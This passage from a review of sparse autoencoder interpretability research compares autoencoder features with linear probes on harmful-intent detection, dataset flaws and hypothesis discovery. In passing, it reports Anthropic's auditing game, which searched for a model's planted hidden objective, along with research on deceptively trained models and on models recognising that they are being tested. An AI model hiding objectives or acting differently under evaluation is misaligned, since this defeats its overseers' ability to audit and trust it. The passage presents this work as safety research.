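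score = w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + w₃(x₃ · v) + …

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is a learned direction for the concept, and the weights w come from a second learned direction that identifies the relevant tokens. The autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7% against this baseline.

A simple method could also find flaws in data, an apparent strength of features. One feature marked sentences as ungrammatical that a well-known grammar dataset labelled grammatical, and it was mostly right. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's examples, they rejected 25% of the labels. An ordinary logistic regression probe identified the same errors, although the feature was more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences.

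Kantamneni and colleagues called their study one carefully evaluated data point. They accepted that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, that more work on autoencoder probes might beat the baselines, and that even a dictionary of true features might bring only a mild advantage. A reader of the *Takeaways* post expanded on the last point, arguing that if a model doesn't represent a task's concept at layer 20, or builds it from many smaller features, a probe restricted to a few features will fail even with a perfect dictionary, while a probe on the whole activation can combine many weak clues. Another commenter agreed that using one layer for every task somewhat favours the baselines, but doubted that it made a big difference.

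### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported on a single safety-relevant task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary, harmless instructions from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and rewordings that the probes hadn't seen in training.

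On these unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with around 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a few meaningful features to carry over better than a direction tuned to the training set.

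The researchers first suspected that the gap came from their dictionaries, which they had trained without any of the model's replies in conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the dictionaries had lost some of the information the task needs.

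They couldn't say why the rest of the gap remained. Harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts, the dictionary may lack some of the important ones, or features for misleading cues may be just as clean as features for the right ones. Marks argued that the test is weak evidence about autoencoders in particular, since a few features from a perfect dictionary might not carry over any better. Neel Nanda replied that if linear probes work on a task people care about and autoencoders don't, that still counts against autoencoders, whatever the reason.

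Autoencoders did help prepare the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful and harmless examples well, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference and others before running the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the features had revealed. The team thought it could probably have found such flaws by other means, given more time.

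Smith and colleagues then lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders, citing their own findings, other groups' results, and flaws such as feature absorption. They thought most of the successes with clear baselines were contrived. In one, removing features stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that a dictionary probably captures easily. They still planned to keep the method as one tool among several, but turned to comparing models with one another and to studying reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive.

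### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accepted these results but thought they all came from one kind of task. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names the concept in advance, which favors methods designed for that concept. Autoencoders should do better when the researcher is trying to discover the concept.

The position paper's main example is a study of news headlines led by Rajiv Movva, one of its authors. His group trained an autoencoder on a vector for each headline, selected the features that best predicted how much attention a headline got, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, counting phrases or using topic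 models, and raters found them more helpful.

In another example, a 2025 Anthropic study used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to examine how Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had chosen the rhyme in advance, and further experiments confirmed this. A researcher could have tested for planning with a probe, but only after thinking to look for it.

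Unreliable features do less harm when researchers use them to suggest hypotheses than when they use them as detectors, because a detector's output gets no second check. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines makes a poor detector, but its description can still suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then test by labeling the headlines directly, without the feature.

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders fail at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This explains why autoencoders do worse than simpler methods when there is plenty of training data, but not why they don't do better with only a handful of examples, where discarding irrelevant information ought to help.

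The exercise with a planted flaw that Amodei described was Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which the flaw was a hidden objective. Some of the teams looking for it could use dictionary features. The game was much closer to the original hopes for the method than a probing contest is, because the auditors didn't know what to look for. But Marks, who worked on the game, acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was also a good baseline. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools is easier than he had realised. An auditor who has the model but not its training data couldn't use that baseline.

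Finding flaws in a dataset is also a discovery task, and a simple probe found the same flaws as the autoencoder features. Kantamneni had to run the probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text to see what it responded to, while the features already had descriptions on Neuronpedia. The researchers found the features considerably easier to use, and thought the probe might miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important cue. So autoencoders' advantage at discovery may often be convenience rather than a unique ability, though convenience matters to an auditor with little time.

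Marks also disagreed about what makes interpretability valuable. He attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He was more hopeful about using it to oversee a model's reasoning when no labelled data can isolate the unwanted part, as with the professors and nurses.

### Comparisons in 2026

Newer evidence hasn't restored the case for autoencoders as general-purpose detectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Conjecture's autoencoders had recovered nearly all of theirs in 2022, on easier data. If dictionaries for real models miss a similar share, a researcher looking for a particular concept will usually not find it, but someone browsing for surprises can still learn from the features that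 are there.

Sparse dictionaries may also compare less favourably with neurons than they did in 2023. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims in its title that a small number of neurons can describe a circuit, whereas Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 to account for half of a simple grammar task.

Peng and colleagues, however, cite growing success on tasks with known concepts, including removing concepts from image generators and finding better ways to choose features for steering. They also point to possible cost savings.

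Laboratories now treat sparse dictionary learning as one option among several. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now judged its work by measurable tasks tied to safety goals. He cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering of activations was more effective than complex methods. That month, his team also released Gemma Scope 2, and he co-authored a toolkit that uses autoencoders to analyse large collections of text.
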